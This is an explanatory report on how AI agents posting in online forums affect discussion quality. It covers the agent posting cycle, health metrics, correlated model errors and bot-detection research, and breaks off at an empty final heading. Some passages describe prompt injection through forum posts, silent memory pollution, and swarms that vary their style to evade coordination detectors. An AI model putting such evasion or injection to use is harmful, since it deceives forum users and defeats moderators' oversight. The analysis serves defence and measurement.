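# How AI agents change the health of shared online discussion

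## What a shared discussion does and how agents take part in it

AI agents are programs that use a language model (software that generates text by continuing the text it receives) to read posts, decide what to do and post without a person approving each step. They now take part in forums, comment threads and social networks that people set up to talk to one another. Bots that follow fixed rules were already posting and moderating on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run discussion forums, years before language models could hold a conversation. The newer programs write fluent text on almost any subject, and anyone with a computer can run one. Whether they harm a discussion depends on how they affect the things people come to it for.

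### What people get from a shared discussion

Suppose someone asks a home-repair forum why their boiler keeps losing pressure. If things go well, a person who has had the same fault answers, and another points out that the answer is wrong for newer boilers. The votes and replies show readers roughly what most people there think. The thread stays up, so the next person with the same boiler problem finds it through a search engine.

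People need shared discussion because they depend on the testimony of others. No one has the time or capacity to master every subject, which is the starting point of *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Testimony is only as good as the checking around it, and on a forum that checking consists of ordinary habits, such as returning to a thread and disagreeing with others. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from earlier research on human platforms. On Reddit, the person who starts a thread comes back to take part in it roughly 30 to 40% of the time, and downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes.

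Votes also influence the people who see them. In a randomised experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, which Zerhoudi and colleagues cite, a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. A few false early votes can therefore shift a thread's apparent opinion, even if every later voter is a real person.

The record has readers far outside the forum, so an uncorrected error in a thread can spread widely. Reddit is one of the sources that AI chatbots cite most often, according to the company executives and outside studies in Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) describes how developers also trained models on billions of Reddit comments, and how OpenAI used Reddit's vote scores to select text for a dataset behind its GPT models.

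### The epistemic commons and what wears it out

The epistemic commons is the shared stock of claims, reasons and judgments that a community produces together and relies on. The word "commons" comes from the study of pastures and fisheries, which many people use and any one of them can spoil. Huang and Siddarth apply it to online resources, including discussion spaces such as Reddit. In these spaces, readers and moderators run short of attention and of readiness to believe a stranger, though reading a post does not use it up the way grazing uses up grass.

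False claims are the most obvious damage. Language models often produce subtle errors that are hard to catch, as Huang and Siddarth warned early on. Marchal and colleagues describe how an agent compiling a report on market sentiment could pick up a fictional story about a company's collapse and report it as news, which other AI systems would then spread. Agents could also generate posts that look like several independent sources agreeing. These are anticipated risks rather than observed cases, but current agents can do each step.

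A post with no useful content can do harm even if nothing in it is false, because readers spend time finding out that it's empty. In July 2026 Reddit counted more than 23 million views of spam a day, while its updated AI systems were blocking about 25,000 spam posts and comments daily, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*. Not all spam comes from agents, and these figures don't show how much of it does.

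A discussion site can lose its users' trust faster than it loses quality. Digg, a site where users vote on links, cut its staff to a small core in March 2026 after relaunching. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts that had undermined votes and comments, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). In a letter to users quoted by 9to5Mac, he wrote that the problem hit Digg harder "because trust is the product". This is a company's account of its own failure, and Mezzell also conceded that Digg had not found a market against larger rivals. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a site that ranks links by votes has little to offer once its users doubt the votes.

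Honest users also come under suspicion. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, a 2023 study of Reddit moderators, already noted that neither people nor machines could reliably tell AI-written posts from human ones. Where neither can, some people will have to defend themselves against accusations of being bots. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attacker can use such accusations to discredit real participants.

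Finally, some contributors leave for private groups, which Schroeder and colleagues say can be safer and better run but expose members to fewer people who disagree with them. Others stop visiting a site, or never start, because they can get its knowledge from a chatbot, and so they don't add to it. Huang and Siddarth describe this as a "paradox of reuse". *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, a 2025 paper, cites research that found such a fall in public knowledge sharing on question-and-answer sites. This can happen on a forum where no agent has ever posted, so a drop in contributions alone is weak evidence that agents are driving people away.

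### Who runs the automated accounts

Automated participants differ in who runs them and in whether they are open about it. Helper and moderation bots are at the harmless end. Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection* gives the example of WikiTextBot, which looked for Wikipedia links in every Reddit post and replied with a summary of the linked page. Moderation bots delete posts that break a forum's stated rules. Readers can usually tell what these accounts are, and anyone who knows a bot's rule can predict what it will do.

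Social bots are automated accounts that present themselves as ordinary users. Most bots that researchers studied before 2023 followed fixed rules. Their operators used them largely to repeat a message or inflate its likes and shares until it looked popular.

Some platforms run commenting agents themselves. On Social.AI, a user writes a post and dozens of agents reply, in the style of follower types the user has picked. Users know the followers are agents. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) reports a study in which 20 people kept a diary of a week on the app. Participants said there were too many replies to attend to and that the replies were too similar. The sample is small and the app is an extreme case, with one human among many agents, but the result suggests that telling users which participants are agents is not enough to keep agents from crowding a conversation.

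A personal agent posts on behalf of the person who installed it. Schroeder and colleagues are mostly concerned with abuse, but they accept that such agents could widen participation if their users disclose them and don't impersonate anyone. A personal agent could help someone who lacks the time to follow a debate or is not fluent in its language.

One operator can also run many agents together as a fleet. Schroeder and colleagues call the malicious version a swarm. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their tone, adjust to the replies they get, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. When the operator of a fleet hides the connection between its accounts, the practice is called coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A University of Zurich team secretly ran a small set of such accounts, with AI-written comments, on a Reddit debating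 forum.

These kinds overlap. The software behind one person's agent can also run a hundred accounts, and readers can't tell from a single post which they are seeing. The harm differs, because one undisclosed agent misleads readers about who is speaking, while a hidden fleet of agents misleads them about how many people agree.

### Agents and people who post AI-written text

An agent chooses which thread to join and decides whether to post, as well as writing the text. A person may instead read a thread, form a view, ask a chatbot to put it into good English and paste in the result. That is not an agent's post, although a language model wrote it and an agent could have posted the same words.

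Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a thread has at least chosen to join that thread, can answer for the claim, and has limited time to post. None of this is true of an agent whose operator may never see the post. Enforcing a rule against AI-written text therefore requires evidence from the wording, while enforcing a rule against agents requires evidence from how the account behaves.

In March 2026, Reddit introduced a policy that labels permitted automated accounts and lets the company ask suspicious accounts to show that a human is behind them. The policy sets no sitewide rule on AI-written text (PPC Land, 2026), but individual communities can make their own. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". He argued that voting and community moderation already cope with poor posts, which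 is reasonable as long as the voters are people.

Some accounts are hard to classify. According to PPC Land, a moderator who runs a script for routine chores could be labeled as automated even if they write every comment by hand in a browser. Asking whether a person approved each post settles most such cases, but an outsider often can't find out.

### One agent's cycle, step by step

The best-documented agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works continuously on its user's own machine. Many of them post on Moltbook, a social network for agents only. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the complete set-up of one representative agent. With that paper and the account by Zerhoudi and colleagues, we can follow an agent through a single round.

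1. The agent wakes on a schedule. A timer called the heartbeat starts it every 30 minutes by default, though Dube and colleagues give a range of up to four hours. This is where volume enters. At the default setting one agent has 48 chances a day to post, and an operator with a hundred agents has 4,800, with nobody at a keyboard.

2. It fetches its instructions and the feed. On Moltbook the agent downloads a checklist from the platform's server every time, then looks at recent posts. Whoever controls that file can change the conduct of every agent that follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced a halving of daily posts after 1 March 2026 to a redesign of the checklist.

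3. The program puts the posts into the model's context, meaning all the text the model works from when it produces its next output. Most of that text is not conversation. In the agent that Dube and colleagues examined, about 25,300 tokens (word fragments) of standing material came first: system instructions, descriptions of tools, and files that gave the agent a name and character. A typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the total. Hidden instructions enter at this step. The model receives its operator's orders and strangers' posts as text in the same context, so a post that contains a command may lead the agent to carry it out. Marchal and colleagues describe current models as still highly susceptible to attacks of this type.

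4. The model chooses whether to reply, vote, write something new or do nothing. The checklist weighs heavily here. Moltbook's told agents to put responding ahead of posting and to "upvote generously". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Copying enters here too, because the model answers with other participants' answers already in front of it. In an experiment in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents each held part of the evidence about a news question and discussed it. Agents running on GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the critical facts over a full discussion, against 19.2% over three rounds without interaction.

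5. It posts. The text appears under an account name, and on a forum shared with people nothing in it need show that a program wrote it or who runs that program. This is the point at which hidden identity matters to readers. The content is often thin: Dube and colleagues classed 47.9% of 2.8 million Moltbook comments as acknowledgements, promotion or stock replies that added no information.

6. It may store a memory. OpenClaw keeps memory in plain text files, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes as daily logs plus a curated file of long-term facts and preferences. By the account of Dube and colleagues, the agent discards what it read in the feed unless it explicitly writes it down, which would help explain why 94.7% of the comments they collected answered the original post and went no deeper. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026)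 qualifies this: material from a background check can remain in the agent's working session and later pass into long-term memory without the user noticing.

Half an hour later the timer fires again, and the feed now includes what this agent and others have posted. This creates a feedback loop in which even an agent that remembers nothing can repeat a claim indefinitely, because the claim stays on the forum and the agent reads it again on its next visit.

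### What carries over from research on older bots

Much of the research on automated accounts concerns programs simpler than AI agents. The Reddit study behind the Terry College of Business article, by Hani Safadi, John Lalor and Nicholas Berente, covers 2005 to 2019, when a typical bot did one thing in one recognisable form. Findings that depend only on a bot taking up a place in a thread probably still apply, since an agent's reply can also take the place of a person's, however well it is written. Findings about detection and persuasion are less likely to apply. Detectors of coordination look for accounts whose activity is too alike to be independent, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that agents can vary their slang and posting rhythm to avoid being detected this way. Readers who are indifferent to a repeated slogan may also respond differently to an account that answers their own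 argument.

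## Choosing measures of a discussion's health

Judging whether agents have harmed a discussion requires knowing what it was like before they arrived. Most of the useful measures come from records a forum already keeps, and the rest need a short survey or a set of test questions. Each measure can improve while the discussion gets worse, so it matters how it is computed.

### Why engagement is not health

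Engagement, measured by counts of views, likes, replies and shares, is the easiest measure to collect. There is a case for using it, since a forum where nobody replies is of no use. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) treats engagement as desirable because it combines interest with participation.

Agents produce engagement simply by running, so engagement figures can make a discussion look healthier than it is. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days of Moltbook, an agents-only network. In that period, 94.6% of posts received at least one comment, and the median wait for the first was 24 seconds. But 93.5% of the comments got no reply, and 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates.

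Engagement is also a poor measure of health in discussions among people. If someone asks about a boiler and gets one correct answer, the discussion has gone well even if nobody posts again, while a quarrel about the same boiler can run to hundreds of replies. Activity counts are still worth recording because most other measures need them as a denominator.

### Human posts and all posts

Every measure below needs to be computed at least twice, once over all posts to describe what a reader sees, and once over human posts alone to describe how people are behaving. Agents can change one of these without changing the other.

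Adding agents to a thread can greatly lower its average toxicity even if the people in it write exactly what they would have written anyway. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) used a classifier that scores comments from 0 to 1 for hostile language. Human comments on Reddit averaged 0.108, and comments by agents with assigned personas averaged 0.035. If a typical human thread gained an equal number of such agent comments, its average would fall by a third, to about 0.07.

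The accuracy of the human-only figure depends on how well the forum knows which accounts are human. If some accounts are doubtful, it helps to recompute the figure without them and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Replies and reciprocity

The unanswered share is the number of contributions that received no reply within a fixed time, divided by all contributions. The time limit is needed because older posts have had longer to receive replies. The share also depends on which contributions are counted. On Moltbook, 5.4% of opening posts and 93.5% of comments went unanswered. The last comment in a thread never has a reply, so the share for comments can't reach zero. The measure is more informative for opening posts, or for first posts by newcomers.

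An agent that replies to everything will bring the share of unanswered posts close to zero even if no person has read them. In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, one type of agent cut the share of participants without a reply from 63% to 27%, while replies between people fell from 0.48 to 0.35 per participant. Separately counting how many people got a reply from another person prevents agent replies from hiding a lack of human ones.

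Direct reciprocity measures how often users answer each other. If an arrow runs from each user to everyone they have replied to, reciprocity is the share of arrows that have a matching arrow in the opposite direction. Holtz found 0.197 on Moltbook and cites 0.3 to 0.7 for some human social networks. The comparison is rough because reciprocity tends to rise with a longer observation period, and Moltbook was only days old. A baseline and a later measurement should therefore cover periods of equal length.

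High reciprocity isn't always good, since two people trading insults are fully reciprocal, and so are two agents that keep thanking each other. Someone has to read a sample of the exchanges to judge their quality. It is also useful to measure reply depth, the number of steps between a comment and the opening post. *Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform* (2024) recommends average depth over maximum depth, because one very long branch can make a whole thread look deep.

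### Concentration of posting and attention

The Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income, measures how unequally people share something. It is 0 when everyone posts equally often and approaches 1 when one account writes nearly everything. If user i has written xᵢ posts, there are n users and the mean is x̄, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of users) / (2n²x̄)

The same formula measures how concentrated attention is if x stands for replies or votes received. The two measures can differ a good deal. On Moltbook, the median agent had received replies from six others but had replied to only one.

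If four people post 1, 1, 1 and 9 times in a week, the Gini coefficient of their post counts is 0.5. If four agents then join and post five times each, the coefficient across all eight accounts falls to 0.34. Participation looks more equal, although one person still writes most of the human posts. If a single operator runs all four agents and we count operators instead of accounts, the coefficient rises to about 0.58. Anyone who publishes a Gini coefficient should also state whether it includes registered users who never post, because including them pushes it towards 1.

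### Range of ideas and tone

Semantic similarity is a number for how close two texts are in meaning. A program called an embedding model turns each comment into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The measure for a thread is the average over all pairs of its n comments:

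S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × (sum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j)

A lower average similarity between comments means a wider range of ideas. Chakraborty and colleagues used only the first 15 comments of each thread, which keeps long and short threads comparable. They found an average of 0.225 for human discussion on Reddit. That figure depends on their embedding model, so it isn't a suitable target for a forum that uses a different one.

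Semantic similarity can make a discussion look more or less varied than it is. Off-topic spam lowers similarity, so a thread full of advertisements can appear rich in ideas. Two comments that contradict each other may score as similar because they share a subject. Removing duplicates before measuring can also hide repetition. Holtz used a simpler measure, word overlap, and found little of it among Moltbook's messages after setting aside exact duplicates, although a third of all messages on the site were copies.

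Toxicity is usually measured as the average classifier score or the share of comments that score above a threshold. It is popular partly because tools for measuring it already exist. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) noted that research on the health of online deliberation focused heavily on civility and neglected other qualities, such as whether participants give evidence or acknowledge one another. A false comment gets a low toxicity score if it is polite. Language models that rate comments also handle irony badly, according to Korre and colleagues, so a forum where sarcasm is the norm should check the scores against its moderators' judgment.

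### Accuracy, trust and staying

Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. A help forum can sample old questions that an expert has since settled and count how often the top-voted reply was right. A forecasting site can wait until outcomes are known and compute the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasting community Metaculus with three language models on 568 resolved questions. The community scored 0.084 and the best model scored 0.161.

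Questions with checkable answers are seldom the ones people argue about most, so accuracy on them measures only part of the forum's judgment. The answers may also have been in the agents' training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked, which is a reason to prefer new questions.

Measuring trust requires a survey. Useful questions cover whether people felt heard, whether they would act on an answer from the forum and whether they think the other participants are human. People can be very wrong about the last of these. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 61% of respondents in the threads without any agents thought at least one participant was an AI. The consent form had told all participants that AI agents might take part, which probably raised the figure. High trust is good only if the forum's answers are accurate, so trust should be measured alongside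 accuracy. Surveys also miss people who have already left the forum.

The last measure is how many humans keep contributing. One way to track this is to count how many of the people who posted in a given month post again within the next three months, with a separate count for newcomers. Total posts are a poor substitute because frequent posting by a few heavy users can hide the loss of many occasional ones.

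### Why independent errors matter

A crowd can be more accurate than most of its members. The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If a group decides by majority vote, and each member votes independently with the same probability above one half of being right, a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. When voters are right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

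Averaging many people's numerical guesses can give an accurate estimate because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors cancel. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* recalls the contest that made this famous, in which people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox and their average came close to the true weight. If the errors of n people are independent, average out to zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error), the variance of the crowd's average is σ²/n. An error that everyone shares doesn't cancel, so if everyone guesses 50 kilograms too high, the average is also 50 kilograms too high, however many people guess.

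Independence here concerns errors. People who agree because each has looked up the right answer cost the crowd nothing.

### What happened when people saw each other's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on how information about other people's estimates affects people's own. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between rounds, depending on the condition, students saw the group's average, all 12 individual estimates or nothing about the others.

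When students saw others' estimates, their own became more alike, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up further from the middle of the ranked estimates, so an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side of the middle before the range contained it. These students also grew more confident in their answers than those in the control condition.

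An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps in reading this result:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

The variance fell and the group's error stayed about the same, so the students' individual errors must have fallen on average. A forum that checked only individual answers would have recorded an improvement, even though the group's answer had not got better.

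Others have disputed how far the finding extends. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which giving people statistics or arguments as feedback made their estimates more accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that influence can help or harm, depending on the first estimates and on how far a few people dominate the network. The students in Zurich also saw only numbers, whereas people on a forum exchange reasons, which can bring in new information. The safest conclusion is that growing agreement and confidence are not evidence of growing accuracy.

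### The effective number of independent judgments

Agents can share errors without reading one another, because many run on the same model or on models trained on similar text. The effective number of independent judgments puts a figure on the loss. Suppose n judgments have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

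This equals the variance that a smaller number of independent judgments would give, namely

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation r between agents' judgments is 0, n agents count as n independent judgments, and when r is 1 they count as one. For any r above zero, the effective number of independent judgments, n_eff, cannot exceed 1/r, so a million agents with a correlation of 0.6 count as fewer than 1.7 independent judgments.

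In this example, 50 agents join 50 people whose errors are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The agents' errors have the same variance, but they have a correlation of 0.6 with one another and none with the people's errors.

1. The humans' average has variance 1/50 = 0.02.
2. The agents' average has variance (1 + 49 × 0.6)/50 = 0.608, so the 50 agents are worth 1.6 independent judgments.
3. The average of all 100 gives each group half the weight, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four. The result is 0.02/4 + 0.608/4 = 0.157.
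4. Independent judgments with variance 1 would give 0.157 if there were 1/0.157 of them, or about 6.

The crowd has doubled in size, and its worth has fallen from 50 independent judgments to about 6.

The correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 models on estimating quantities that nobody can know exactly. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from one model. If all 50 agents ran on a single model with a correlation of 0.91, the variance in the example would be 0.23 and the whole crowd would be worth about four judgments. On any one question, the shared part of the error biases all the copies in the same direction, so the error of teams of 30 copies was only 1.7% lower than a single agent's, at the median.

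The correlation between models' errors varies by task. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 among three well-known models on forecasts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models that classified how pairs of sentences relate, which made them worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged answers, which made them worth 3.5 independent votes. Most of these models are older or smaller than the best ones now available, but the best models' errors are probably no less correlated, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

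### When adding agents would help

The example assumes that no one is biased, that all errors are equally large, that all judgments get equal weight and that people's errors are independent of one another. The last assumption overstates the accuracy of the people's average, since Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At a correlation of 0.2, the average of the 50 people has a variance of 0.216, the same as the average of only 4.6 independent judgments. Adding the 50 agents lowers the variance slightly, to 0.206. But this gain disappears if the agents' errors have a correlation of even 0.02 with the people's, which seems likely because models learn from what people write.

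With the original 50 independent people, agents would help in several cases:

- **There are very few of them.** One or two agents bring the variance just below 0.02, and a third takes it above.
- **They are much more accurate than people.** With 50 agents correlated at 0.6, each agent's error variance would have to be below about a tenth of a person's.
- **Their errors are nearly independent.** With errors as large as people's, the correlation among the agents would have to be below about 0.04.
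- **Their judgments get less weight.** If the agents' average counts for about 3% of the total, the variance falls to 0.0194.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model's list lacked the correct diagnosis, an individual physician named it in 30 to 38% of cases. The study also weighted each model, and the physicians as a group, by past accuracy. An ordinary forum vote instead counts every account equally, so an operator with 50 accounts gets 50 votes.

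### What to record before agents arrive

A baseline should cover at least a few ordinary weeks, and preferably the same season as the later comparison. It is better to save raw records than finished scores, since definitions may need changing later:

- every post with its author, time and the post it answers, including posts that moderators later remove
- votes with their times, if the platform keeps them
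- account creation dates, and any declared operator or automated status
- replies to a short trust survey, including some from people who have stopped posting
- answers to a fixed set of test questions, with individual estimates collected before people see one another's
- the exact versions of the embedding model and toxicity classifier, because scores from different versions are not comparable

The data that forums most often lack are independent first estimates, which n_eff depends on. Calculating the correlation r requires comparing participants' errors across many questions. Measuring a similar forum without agents over the same weeks helps separate the agents' effect from changes in the season or the news.

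Many forums already have agents, so they can no longer record a baseline without them. The next best baseline is old threads. Chakraborty and colleagues took their human benchmark from Reddit comments written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Such threads contain almost no AI-written text, but the topics and the membership may have changed since.

Some measures will probably improve while others worsen. The unanswered share can fall while people answer each other less. If polite agents repeat an error, average toxicity and accuracy can both fall. When occasional posters leave, the number of human contributors drops, but the Gini coefficient among those who remain may improve. Trust can rise as opinions converge, whether or not those opinions are correct.

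A forum has to decide in advance which measures take priority. A home repair forum would prioritize accuracy and the number of people who still answer questions. A bereavement group has few answers to check, so it would put more weight on whether members feel heard, and by whom.

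## Estimating how many participants are automated or coordinated

A forum that wants to measure human conversation separately has to know roughly which of its accounts are automated, but the people who run such accounts often hide it. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) noted that nobody knew how many social bots there were and that estimates varied wildly. Researchers have tried scoring accounts on their behaviour and texts on their wording, and searching for groups of accounts that act together. Any of these methods can give a badly wrong count if nobody measures its error rate on that forum.

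### Scoring accounts with Botometer

Botometer, a program from Indiana University, was for years the standard tool for finding bots on Twitter (now X). Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, put its use at about a quarter of a million queries a day. It worked as follows:

1. Researchers gathered accounts that already had a label of "bot" or "human". Some labels came from people who had looked at the accounts, and others from lists of purchased followers, self-declared bots or celebrities.
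2. For each account, the program computed more than 1,000 features, such as the account's age, the length of its name, the timing of its tweets and the number of nouns and verbs in them.
3. A classifier called a random forest, which consists of many simple decision rules, learned which features went with which label.
4. To score a new account, the program fetched its 200 latest tweets and other people's tweets mentioning it, and computed the same features. Each rule then voted "bot" or "human". The votes gave a score between 0 and 1.

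Botometer had an AUC of 0.99 on the labelled accounts, which means that it would score a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human 99% of the time. But this test only covers accounts like those the program learned from. Bots in one collection often come from one operator and share some quirk, so a classifier can do well by learning the quirk. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) makes this criticism of the standard collections, based on tests with classifiers that use very few features.

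A bot score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. To count bots, a researcher has to choose a threshold and treat every account above it as automated. The choice can reverse a result. Yang and colleagues compared tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but at 0.7 the order reversed.

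The best-known estimate from such scores, published in 2017, was that about 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. *The Botization of Science* (Arroyo-Machado, Herrera-Viedma and Torres-Salinas, 2023) lists it alongside Twitter's own figure of 8% and Elon Musk's figure of 33%, which he gave before he bought the company. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022), the 15% came from an early version of Botometer, and nobody had checked the flagged accounts by hand. Later versions of the tool used 15% as an assumption when converting scores into probabilities.

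### What happened when researchers looked at the flagged accounts

To check two studies that had counted bots with Botometer, Gallwitz and Kreil examined samples of the accounts. One study had reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Its data were not available, so Gallwitz and Kreil collected the followers again in May 2019 and applied the same threshold. This time Botometer flagged 51.8% of about 522,000 accounts. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, read through every 2,500th, and found no bots among these 109 accounts. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and a single tweet was enough to give a new account a score close to the maximum.

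The other study concerned tweets about vaccines, and its research team shared the list of 197,971 accounts it had flagged. Gallwitz and Kreil drew a sample of 132, of which 121 still existed. They found no sign of automation in 116 accounts, many of which belonged to doctors and researchers tweeting under their own names. The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as posting Dutch job openings.

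Other teams had similar results. In a study of the debate about masks, researchers labelled 500 accounts by hand and found no bots, while Botometer had flagged 29. The tool also missed real bots in a 2019 test, classing 60.7% of the accounts in a public collection of bots as human.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting accounts above a threshold is circular. The threshold that results in the fewest misclassified accounts depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Someone who expects many bots will tend to choose a low threshold and so find many.

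They found no bots among 109 accounts, but that result is compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or roughly 7,300, being bots. They also didn't check accounts that the tool had scored as human, and some of the 11 deleted accounts on the vaccine list may have been bots. Their best guess of zero bots for the German parties is reasonable given the sample, but they haven't shown that there were none.

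### The reply from the tool's authors

Two of Botometer's authors joined a reply, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They make three main objections:

- **The test accounts were unusual.** Gallwitz and Kreil had run Botometer on members of Congress and other public figures, whose accounts are often managed by staff. This is a good objection to those tests, but it doesn't apply to the 230 accounts drawn from the two lists of flagged accounts.
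- **The definition of a bot was different.** Botometer's authors count any partly automated account as a bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil counted accounts that forwarded posts from other apps as human. The difference is real but small here. Gallwitz and Kreil describe about eight such accounts among the 109, so a wider definition would not turn most of the sample into bots.
- **The conclusion was too broad.** Gallwitz and Kreil called the whole field "fundamentally flawed" after testing one detector. Other methods examine groups of accounts, and their findings don't depend on Botometer.

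Cresci and colleagues also concede that bot detection is nowhere near solved and that no detector finds every type of bot. They say researchers should always check some of a detector's results by hand, even when the detector is well established. Yang and colleagues had already advised comparing the scores of whole groups instead of judging individual accounts. That can work if the tool makes the same mistakes in both groups, which researchers also have to check.

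This exchange shows that estimates of Twitter's bot share based on unchecked detector scores are unreliable. It doesn't show that deceptive bots were rare, because a detector that flags the wrong accounts can't tell us how common they were.

Studies of openly automated accounts are more reliable. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues looked for accounts such as feeds that announce new papers, and tested their criteria on a sample of their own data. They required a high Botometer score and more than eight mentions of papers. The second requirement excluded barely used accounts, which Botometer tends to misjudge. The identified accounts made up 0.23% of all accounts that mentioned scientific papers but posted 11.53% of the original tweets, and 39.4% in mathematics. A forum should estimate the share of accounts and the share of posts separately, because a few automated accounts can write much of what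 people read.

### Scoring text

Text detectors ignore the account and ask whether a language model probably wrote the words. One widely used detector, Fast-DetectGPT, runs a text through a small language model, which assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. If L is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, the score is

d = (L − expected L) / (standard deviation of L)

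The expected value and standard deviation are those L would have if each word were sampled from the small model. Machine-written text tends to score higher because language models tend to produce probable words. Scores for short comments are less reliable because they average over fewer words.

*Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used this detector on 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. It scored only comments of at least 250 tokens, 9 million of the 38 million, and counted a comment as AI-written if the estimated probability was at least 0.99. The monthly share of AI-written comments peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers, 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience, and never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics. In most months the share was far lower than these peaks.

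La Cava and colleagues regard their figures as conservative, since lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubles them, but the figure for r/teenagers may be too high. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out, and many of the flagged comments were repetitive and had no punctuation. La Cava and colleagues suggest that older text generators wrote them. False positives seem at least as likely, because repetitive text is easy for a model to predict whoever wrote it.

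In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) examined whether AI-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones in communities where people ask for practical advice. Instead of labelling individual texts, they compared the average AI-detector score in these communities with the average in hobby communities, before ChatGPT's release and again in 2024 and 2025. If the detector always scores a community's writing style too high, that error is present in both periods and cancels out of the change between them.

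The average score fell everywhere, but it fell by 0.053 units less in the advice communities than in the hobby communities. To turn this difference into a share of posts, Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models write posts to match 300 real ones and measured how much higher the machine versions scored. For GPT-4o the gap was 2.48 units, which gives 0.053/2.48, or 2.1% of posts. For the model that was hardest to detect, the gap was 1.56 units, which gives 3.4%. The share of AI-written posts had therefore risen by about 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities.

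This figure measures the difference between the two kinds of community, not the total share of AI-written posts. If AI had written an extra 20% of posts in both, the figure would have been zero. The evidence on comments is even weaker. Ibrahim and Zaki found no extra rise using Fast-DetectGPT, but it barely distinguished human comments from those written by three of the four models. A second detector also showed no extra rise. It recognised comments by two of the models reasonably well but could have missed those by the other two.

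### Why AI-written text is not a count of agents

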